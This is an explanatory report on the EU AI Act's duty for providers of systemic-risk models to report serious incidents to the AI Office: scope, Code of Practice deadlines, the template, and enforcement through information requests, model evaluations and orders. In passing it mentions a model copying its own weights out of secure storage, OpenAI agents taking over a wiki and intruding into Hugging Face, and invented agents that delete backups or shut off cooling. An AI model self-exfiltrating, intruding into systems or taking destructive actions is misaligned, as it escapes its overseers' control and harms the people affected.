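# Serious-incident reports to the EU AI Office, a regulator that also evaluates models

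## The AI Office, the models it supervises and the institutes it is compared with

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office also evaluates these models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that offer them. Britain and the United States instead have government institutes that test models but cannot compel or punish anyone.

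The AI Office is slightly older than the law it enforces. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, and the Commission wanted preparations to start before the formal vote. It therefore founded the office through the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February. In late May Bonini (2024) reported that the office would probably be at work from 16 June, and 

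 data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* also dates the launch to June 2024.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, rather than a separate agency, and it works under that department's annual plan. Its officials came from posts the department already had, and its operating money comes from an EU funding programme for digital technology. The Commission's founding decision gave the office the job of helping to prepare Commission decisions, and the Commission's *European AI Office* likewise describes the powers to evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions as powers of the Commission. Saying that the AI Office fines a company is therefore shorthand for the Commission deciding on a fine after the office has done the groundwork.

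The office's founding tasks also include speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI and helping the EU's competitiveness, which are in tension with its role as a supervisor. Of its six units, two have names that suggest supervision ("AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance"), while the others deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for societal good. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. The office's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people are free to read an incident report or test a model.

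### Which models fall under the duty

EU law distinguishes a model from a system. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. For example, a chatbot on a phone is a system that contains a language model, which writes its replies. The same model can be used in a chatbot, a programming tool and a customer-service line at once, so a single flaw in it can appear in products from many companies. AI agents, which take in information and act on it, have no legal category of their own. The Commission treats an agent as a system that typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and the rules for systems and for models can both apply to it.

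A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is the amount of computing typically needed to train a model with one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on a large body of data. A model above this threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

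The duty to report serious incidents applies to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the models that the Act treats as capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. A model enters the class by either of two routes:

- Its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the cumulative computing used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.
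- The Commission designates it, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

Designation matters because the amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. A developer may train a very capable model with less computing than the threshold, and the Commission can still designate it. In deciding, the Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools. It must also adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary.

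A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. Large training runs need planning, so a company usually knows in advance whether its model will cross this threshold. A company that decides on a run of 2 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins. The count includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible.

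A company can contest the classification with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The duties still apply unless and until the European Commission accepts the argument. Good safeguards are generally not enough to get a model out of the class, because the Commission considers that the model still presents the risk even if safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. Releasing a model as open source does not get it out of the class either, although it can spare the makers of less capable models some paperwork.

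The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An employer that buys licences for its staff is not a provider. A company that modifies someone else's model can become one if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. A company that cannot know or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model should instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

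Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and the hardware behind them against intrusion. Providers must also track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is, broadly, an event that leads to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), such as a person's death. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, or can argue that another method is adequate.

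These rules for models bind only providers. A hospital or bank that uses a model may be the first to see the harm, but it has no duty under this part of the Act to tell the AI Office. Reports under Article 55 therefore depend on what the provider has noticed or heard from its customers.

### Four tasks that one body or several may hold

People who argue about incident reporting tend to confuse four kinds of work. Receiving reports means collecting and recording companies' accounts of serious incidents. Evaluating models means running technical tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work, which an evaluator can do even if no incident has occurred. Investigating causes means working out why a particular incident happened. Enforcing the law means establishing that a company broke a rule, ordering it to fix the problem and, where the law allows, fining it.

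Officials use the word "investigate" both for finding causes and for enforcing law, so the two are easy to confuse. In the decision that founded the AI Office, the European Commission told it to investigate "possible infringements", which is part of enforcing law. A company can break the Act without hurting anyone, for instance by failing to notify a model, and a model can cause harm even if its provider followed every rule. Once investigators have settled who is at fault, they can end an inquiry into a breach, but they have to continue an inquiry into causes until they find what would prevent a repetition.

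The EU has given the AI Office three of the four tasks: receiving reports, evaluating models and doing the work of enforcement. The Commission takes the formal decisions. The fourth task, investigating causes, is less clearly assigned. The office's founding decision includes monitoring for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models, which is similar, but the provider has to give the first account of an incident and of possible corrective measures.

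National authorities have little say over the models themselves, since the Commission alone supervises them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk, a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office too. The office then passes the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the office's new role over systems.

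### When the rules apply

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including incident reports for those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main requirements for the two groups of high-risk systems |

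The last row covers a point that people often misunderstand. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus is widely described as a postponement. That is correct for high-risk systems, but lawmakers did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

For a year, providers had a duty to report but faced no fine from the Commission for neglecting it. The European Commission asked for proactive reporting during that time and said it would treat companies as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the full powers took effect in August 2026. How companies behaved before that date is weak evidence of how they will behave once they can be fined.

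It can be hard to tell which models the 2027 date applies to. The European Commission counts all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as one model. Suppose a company put a model on the EU market in May 2025, trained it further and sold the result under a new name in 2026. Legally, the new product could still be the old model, with duties that start only in August 2027. The Commission accepts that this can happen and adds that identifying such a case may require unpublished details of the training. An outsider who hears of an incident in 2026 therefore cannot always tell from the product's name and release date whether its provider already had to report it.

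### Institutes without powers, and three views

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. They depend on companies' cooperation, and neither can order a company to hand over a model or fine it for refusing. Of the four tasks, their main one is evaluating models, and they do not enforce law.

One view is that a single regulator should receive incident reports, test models and enforce the rules, broadly as the AI Office does. Staff who read a report can then decide at once what to test, demand missing documents and start work on an order to fix the fault, without having to persuade another agency to act. The objection is that a company that expects its report to be used in a case against it will have its lawyers write the report, and will interpret the definition of a serious incident as narrowly as it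 can.

Others would rely on institutes without legal powers. Engineers may speak more freely to evaluators who cannot punish their employer, and a company may give these evaluators access to a model before release, when faults are easier to fix. But this cooperation is voluntary, so a company can withhold it, and it has the most reason to do so when it has bad news to report.

The remaining view is that the law should compel reports but keep them away from the enforcer. A separate body could receive them, or the law could grant use protection, a rule that a report may not be used as evidence to punish whoever made it. The enforcer may then learn of a danger late, or have to establish the same facts a second time. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council limited the use of information that the AI Office gathers with its new powers over systems to the purposes of the AI Act.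 Those purposes include fining companies under the Act, so this limit, unlike use protection, does not shield a company from the penalty it is most likely to fear.

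## What must be reported, how fast and in what form

The legal duty to report is in a single clause of the AI Act, Article 55(1)(c). Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the clause, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The clause does not list the report's contents, prescribe a form or set a deadline in days. Most of that detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, so a company that has signed the Code knows its obligations much more precisely than one that has not.

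A company has to start keeping track before anything goes wrong. If it starts saving logs only when it hears of a death, its servers may already have overwritten the ones it needs. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives a similar reason for setting up tracking in advance: the relevant information is often scattered, and some of it may be gone by the time anyone at the company learns of the incident. Documenting an incident means recording what the company found. To comply with the law, the company must also report the incident.

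Whether a provider has reported "without undue delay" depends on the circumstances. A provider that needs a week to find out whether its model played any part in the incident has a better excuse than one that spends the week agreeing on a press statement. But the Act sets no limit in days, so a company can argue afterwards that its delay was justified.

The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities, the bodies that apply the Act in each member state. The clause does not specify when a national report is appropriate, and the Code's wording, "as applicable", is no clearer. An accident at a hospital in one country would be a plausible case, since officials there can visit the site.

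A report must also cover possible corrective measures to fix the problem or stop it from recurring. The Commission seems to take this part seriously. In September 2026, after OpenAI submitted a report, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act requires such notifications to be precise and accurate about the proposed measures, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

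### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes any of these harms, even indirectly:

- the death of a person, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
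- serious harm to property or the environment.

A disruption of infrastructure has to be serious and irreversible to be reportable, so on a literal reading a blackout that engineers reverse within hours may not count. But a breach of fundamental rights doesn't have to be either, so unlawful discrimination against a single job applicant could be enough.

A serious incident must also have actually led to a listed harm, whereas the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects. This excludes some alarming events. For example, Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, concluded that the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold.

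Causation is easier to satisfy, because an indirect link is enough. According to Seghir and van den Broek, of the consultancy RSM, the same is true under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, where an AI output can count as a cause if it steers a person towards a harmful choice. One example would be a chatbot's wrong answer that leads a doctor to give a fatal dose. The guidance does not cover model providers' reporting duty, but it interprets the same definition, and the Commission would need a good reason to interpret "indirectly" differently for them.

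A harder problem is that the definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds the provider of a model. The study *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* describes this as a contradiction. The mismatch often makes no practical difference, because a model usually does harm through a product that contains it. But the wording is awkward when an incident concerns only the system or only the model. If a medical chatbot shows one patient's records to another because of a database bug, an AI system has malfunctioned, but the company that made the underlying language model has nothing to correct. And if thieves copy a model from a server where it is not running in any product, the model is central to the event, but it is hard to say which AI system has malfunctioned.

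The Code deals with the first case by tying its deadlines to the involvement of the signatory's model in the incident. It cannot fully settle the second, because its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports a broader reading because it refers to the development or use of a model causing a serious incident. A recital can help interpret the definition but cannot replace it. The same uncertainty affects models that cause harm during testing, where the Act's research exemption is also relevant.

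The study also points out a difference of scale between the Act's preamble, which describes systemic risks as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, and Article 3(49), which refers to harm to "a person". The definition gives little support to a provider that might argue it need only report large disasters, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting the death of one person.

### How signatories look for incidents

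Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for complying with the clause. It applies throughout a model's life, and signatories promise to devote resources to the work in line with the severity of the incident and their model's part in it.

Measure 9.1 covers how signatories find out about serious incidents. They will "consider" the methods that Measure 3.5 of the same chapter suggests for monitoring a model once it is on the market. One of these, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), is to watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. A signatory that considers this method and decides against it has arguably kept its commitment. The Code is firmer about other sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases,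 which signatories will review.

Signatories must also tell customers, users and companies that build on or modify the model about direct channels for reporting harm, either to the signatory or to the AI Office. No one is obliged to use these channels. The Code adds the words "if available", so it is unclear whether a signatory without a channel must create one.

The AI Office met the signatories as a group on 17 July 2026 and raised the question of how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

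### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information. Seven belong in the initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do, if anything;
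7. what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything.

The remaining two can come later. One is a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs that led to the incident and why the model produced them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Saying that an agent deleted a backup and a clinic lost its patient records describes only the chain of events. A root cause analysis would have to explain why the agent deleted the backup, for instance because a user's instruction was ambiguous and a filter for destructive commands had been switched off.

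The ninth item is any pattern from the signatory's monitoring that can reasonably be linked to the incident, such as data on near misses. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. If the same agent had tried to delete backups at forty other clinics and failed each time, those attempts would belong under this item.

Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and must record what they do not yet know. They can redact details where other EU law requires it, which matters because model inputs may contain personal data. The level of detail depends on the incident's severity. Under the chapter, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the signatory investigates the causes.

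Hennis notes that the Act never mentions near misses and that the Code mentions them in three measures, on updating a company's safety framework, updating its report on a model and identifying systemic risks. Measure 9.2 also mentions them, and it is the only one that can bring them into an incident report, though only when a serious incident has also occurred. A company with a hundred near misses and no serious incident therefore has no deadline under Commitment 9. It may have to reassess its safety framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, if the near misses suggest that those risks have become unacceptable. If it then updates the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The office could therefore learn of the problem from the revised framework, some time after the events.

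### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's Code sets these deadlines:

| Report | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Initial | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days after awareness |
| Initial | Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
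| Initial | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness |
| Intermediate | Incident still unresolved | At least every four weeks after the initial report |
| Final | Incident resolved | Within 60 days of resolution |

A death has a longer reporting deadline than a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines do not depend only on the severity of the harm. The drafters may have set shorter deadlines for events that can spread while officials wait. If an incident falls into several categories, the shortest deadline should apply, since each deadline applies independently. A cyberattack that kills a patient would therefore require a report within five days.

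"Awareness" means the signatory knows its model was involved in the incident, even if it does not know that the model caused the harm. The deadline applies if the signatory establishes a causal relationship or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The Code does not define this phrase as a percentage, but it requires more than a theoretical possibility and less than proof. If a company knows its agent was operating a machine when the machine injured someone, and has a credible reason to think the agent caused the injury, it must report by the deadline even if its engineers have not finished their analysis.

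If a company knows of an accident but not that its model was involved, its deadline has not begun. Poor monitoring can therefore postpone a report. The Code tries to prevent this through the searches in Measure 9.1, but these work only if signatories carry them out well. The chapter's glossary does not define whose knowledge counts. A customer-support worker may read a complaint that names the model several days before the legal department hears of it, and a company would probably prefer to count from the later date.

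The measure's deadlines are in "days", whereas the deadline for submitting a safety framework is in "business days", so weekends presumably count. There is also an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define. A signatory can cover several similar incidents that occur within the reporting period in one report if it meets the deadline for the first.

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, the timing of which depends largely on the signatory. The Code defines an incident as resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. There is no deadline for adopting these measures, so an incident can remain unresolved for a year, with an update every four weeks. Those updates must include the root cause only "as available", and they are no longer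 required once the incident is resolved. The AI Office may therefore wait months to learn the root cause, the information that would best help it prevent a repetition.

### Whether a cybersecurity breach is enough

The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, although Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. The Code expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Exfiltration covers both theft by an intruder and a model copying itself out of secure storage.

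On its wording, the Code's category goes beyond the statutory definition. For example, thieves might copy a model's weights and do nothing with them for a month, without killing anyone or disrupting the power grid. A lawyer could call the theft serious harm to property, but the company would still have its own copy, and the phrase better fits a burnt warehouse.

It is less certain that a signatory must report such a theft. The glossary gives priority to the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under that definition, the five-day rule would only speed up reports of breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. For example, a report of a cyberattack that seriously damages property would be due in 5 days instead of 15. But Measure 9.3 lists a breach as a separate outcome, alongside death and damaged infrastructure. Under the chapter, signatories are also meant to interpret their commitments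 in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The theft of a highly capable model's weights bears closely on that purpose.

The Act's definition explicitly takes priority over the Code's, and a voluntary code cannot expand a legal duty. A signatory that does not report a theft that caused no further harm may therefore be breaking its commitment under the Code while still complying with Article 55(1)(c). Reporting is safer for a signatory, while a company that has not signed the Code has a stronger argument for not reporting.

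Many breaches will meet the statutory definition anyway. An attack that exposes personal data may involve an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and an attack on a hospital can injure patients. But Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

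### An invented case from awareness to final report

Suppose a software company sells an agent that controls cold stores and runs on a model from a provider that has signed the chapter. On Tuesday 6 October 2026 the agent turns off the cooling at a warehouse in Belgium, and medicines worth several million euros spoil. Nobody is hurt. The software company complains to the provider on Friday 9 October. On Monday 12 October one of the provider's engineers compares the logs and confirms that the model sent the command. A faulty temperature sensor may have prompted the command, but the engineer thinks the model was likely at fault.

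The provider now knows that its model was involved and reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Serious harm to property must be reported within 15 days, so the initial report is due on Tuesday 27 October. The provider sends it that day, with the dates, the loss, the chain of events and a note that it does not yet know why the model sent the command. The AI Office could object that the complaint of 9 October had already made the provider aware. The deadline would then have been Saturday 24 October, and the report would be three days late.

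The incident is still unresolved, so the provider sends updates on 24 November and 22 December. The second update reports that the model tended to rely on a single sensor even when others gave conflicting readings. The provider tests a fix to confirm that the model now checks conflicting readings, looks for the same fault in other uses, and adopts the fix on Friday 15 January 2027. If this resolves the incident, the update due on 19 January is no longer required, and the final report is due by Tuesday 16 March, 23 weeks after the medicines spoiled.

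Under Measure 9.4, the provider must keep each document for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It must keep the engineer's notes of 12 October 2026 until at least October 2031, and a final report dated 16 March 2027 until at least March 2032.

If someone had died in the warehouse, the initial report would have been due sooner, on 22 October. If the incident had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the report would have been due on 14 October, two days after the engineer looked at the logs.

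### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports as a PDF and a Word file. The template's fields follow the information in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), and providers can use it to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c). According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent and transparent.

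A common form should make it easier to compare incidents from different companies, especially if each company would otherwise choose its own headings. It may be less convenient for following one incident over time. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since the reports come in stages. This implies that the template has no such field. If so, the provider in the warehouse case would have to make clear in some other way that its December report updated the one from October.

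The template did not add a legal duty. A provider could presumably send the same information in another format but would gain little by doing so.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code still has to track, document and report serious incidents, because that duty comes from the Act. It has not committed to the Code's reporting deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, its four-weekly updates or its five years of record-keeping. If the Commission challenges it, the provider has to show that its own method meets the legal standard, including the requirement to report without undue delay.

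The deadlines in the European Commission's Code are likely to matter even for companies that have not signed it. Officials who receive most reports of deaths within ten days will want to know why a non-signatory needed thirty. The company can answer that its investigation was unusually difficult, and the Act allows for that explanation. Signing does not give complete protection either, since the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A commentary by act legal calls the contents of Commitment 9 "binding obligations", which is too strong because the same commentary describes the Code as voluntary. Missing a deadline breaks a commitment under the Code, but it breaks the law only if the delay was undue.

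The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in early 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 9 and its incident deadlines, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta had not signed, so for any model in the systemic-risk class it would have to rely on Article 55(1)(c) and its own account of what that requires.

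The total of 29 is a poor guide to how many companies may have to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Smaller companies may also be exempt from some of the Code's reporting commitments.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

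Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, a duty that is easy to confuse with the one in Article 55. Article 73 reports generally go to national authorities, except those that the Digital Omnibus redirected to the AI Office.

Article 73 sets fixed legal deadlines for companies that make high-risk systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) gives these as 15, 10 and 2 days, and a provider may begin with an incomplete report. For the most capable models, the Act requires only that reports be made "without undue delay". The Code sets the same three deadlines for these models and adds the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but its deadlines are voluntary.

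The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with its own reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. It mentions the duty under Article 55(1)(c) in the draft but states that the guidance does not cover it (European Commission, 2025). Model providers can therefore use the draft only as a weak indication of how the Commission interprets the shared definition, because a consultation draft is not its final position.

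Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. After that, a company could have to file two reports about one event, for instance if it makes a systemic-risk model and also sells a high-risk system built on someone else's model. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies with both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.

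## How a report can lead to an evaluation, an order or a fine

The AI Act does not specify what the AI Office must do with an incident report. A report does not open a case by itself, and the office has no deadline for answering it. If a report worries the office or the Commission, Articles 90 to 94 and 101 let them demand documents, test the model, order the provider to change or withdraw it, and fine the provider. They can skip steps. For example, the Commission can fine a company for hiding an incident without first testing its model.

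The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's "first tool of choice", and says the office may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. After the medicines spoiled in the invented Belgian case, the office's engineers might call the provider's engineers and ask why one faulty sensor was enough to make the agent turn off the cooling. The Act also lets the office start a similar structured dialogue before a request for information, an evaluation or an order. A provider can decline to talk, because Article 101 does not list refusal among its grounds for a fine, but it would probably receive a formal request soon afterwards.

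### Requests for information

A request for information is a formal demand for documents or answers. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documents that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess a provider's compliance with the Act. It does not need to suspect a breach first. An incident report could therefore lead to a request on the day it arrives, as could a newspaper article about an incident that nobody had reported to the AI Office.

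In the Belgian case, the Commission might ask for the engineer's comparison of the logs and the number of other customers whose agents had ignored conflicting sensor readings. It might also ask for the complaint of 9 October, which would help it decide whether the provider was aware of the incident three days earlier than it claimed.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider or its representative must answer. The provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers began to apply. A provider that needs more time can ask for it before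 the deadline. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm its investigation.

An incident report may leave gaps, but once the Commission asks a specific question in a request for information, the provider can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, even if it did nothing wrong in the original incident. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the office cannot assess compliance without reliable information about the models. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

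### Testing the model

The office may not be able to settle the matter from documents alone. For example, the provider in the Belgian case might say it has fixed the fault and send the results of ten simulated sensor failures, when the office thinks it would take a thousand to reveal a rare error.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives:

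- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered through requests is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

The ten simulated failures would fit the compliance purpose, because the Commission has requested information and received an inadequate answer. The office can investigate a systemic risk without sending a request first. Lawfare describes a qualified alert as the trigger for this kind of evaluation, but the words "in particular" allow other triggers, and a serious incident report is an obvious candidate. A fault affecting one warehouse of medicines would hardly amount to a systemic risk at EU level, but the same fault might if it occurred in agents that control hospital ventilation across ten countries.

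The provider must give the evaluators access to the model, and the implementing regulation allows the Commission to ask for a lot. Access can include:

- an application programming interface, the channel through which customers' software normally sends text to a model and gets replies;
- the source code and the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

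The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. An evaluator with that access could pause the cold-store agent just after it reads the faulty sensor, change one value and see whether the agent still turns off the cooling. An evaluator who could only send messages to the model would have to infer the cause from its replies.

The provider must also ensure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation, so granting access but allowing only a few queries an hour would not be enough. The Commission can require it to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them.

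In return, the provider is entitled to know the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, and the European Commission has to keep the access appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, either directly from the Scientific Panel or through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure. It must take into account whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they see confidential. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. An objection gives the Commission grounds to end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

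The rule on contracts could matter a lot, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and the companies want to hire them too. According to *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that draws on a Politico analysis, the AI Office has hired specialists from METR, a Californian research organisation. OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. If METR did that work under contract, the Commission would have to consider this before appointing it to evaluate an OpenAI model in the following year, although the regulation does not prohibit the appointment.

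A right of access also does not guarantee quick access. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Mythos, a model by the American company Anthropic, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Fining a provider would do little to remove an obstacle that another government created.

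### Alerts from the Scientific Panel and complaints from outsiders

Providers may miss an incident or decide that it does not meet the definition, so the office needs other ways to learn about dangerous models. One is the Scientific Panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

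An alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Article 90 does not give the provider a hearing before the panel votes. The alert imposes no duty on the provider, and the Commission does not have to act on it. If the Commission wants to act, it informs the Board and then uses the same powers to request information, evaluate the model or order measures.

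The panel can raise an alarm before anyone is harmed. For instance, it could regard an agent's failed attempts to delete forty clinics' backups as evidence of a concrete risk, even though the provider would not have to report them as a serious incident. But the panel would first have to learn of the attempts, and Article 90 does not entitle it to see what providers send to the office. It can submit a substantiated request for information it needs for its tasks, and the Commission may then ask the provider for it.

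Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects a complaint can cover. In the Belgian case, the software company that sells the cold-store agent could complain if the model's provider never reported the spoiled medicines. It would have to sign the form and explain its case, which may be awkward because its product depends on the provider.

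An employee of the provider can report more safely through the office's whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A victim, such as the owner of the warehouse, has no dedicated channel for complaining that a provider did not report an incident, because the office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers.

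### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission the power to "request" measures from providers. The word is milder than the power, since the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
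- implement measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The item on compliance covers Article 53, which contains the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose model providers, and Article 54, which concerns the representatives of providers from outside the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. Read literally, the item does not let the Commission order a company to file a missing report. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Commission can request the same information and fine the company if it does not answer. Recital 164, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also describes requests for measures as a way of enforcing providers' obligations in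 general.

The more important condition is that the Commission can order risk reduction only after an evaluation, so a report alone is not enough, however alarming. If a provider reports that its model helped someone attack a power grid and then does nothing, the office has to test the model before the Commission can order specific safeguards under this item. The text does not attach the same condition to withdrawing the model from the market, although withdrawal is usually the harsher measure. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, and a provider would surely argue that a smaller change should have come first.

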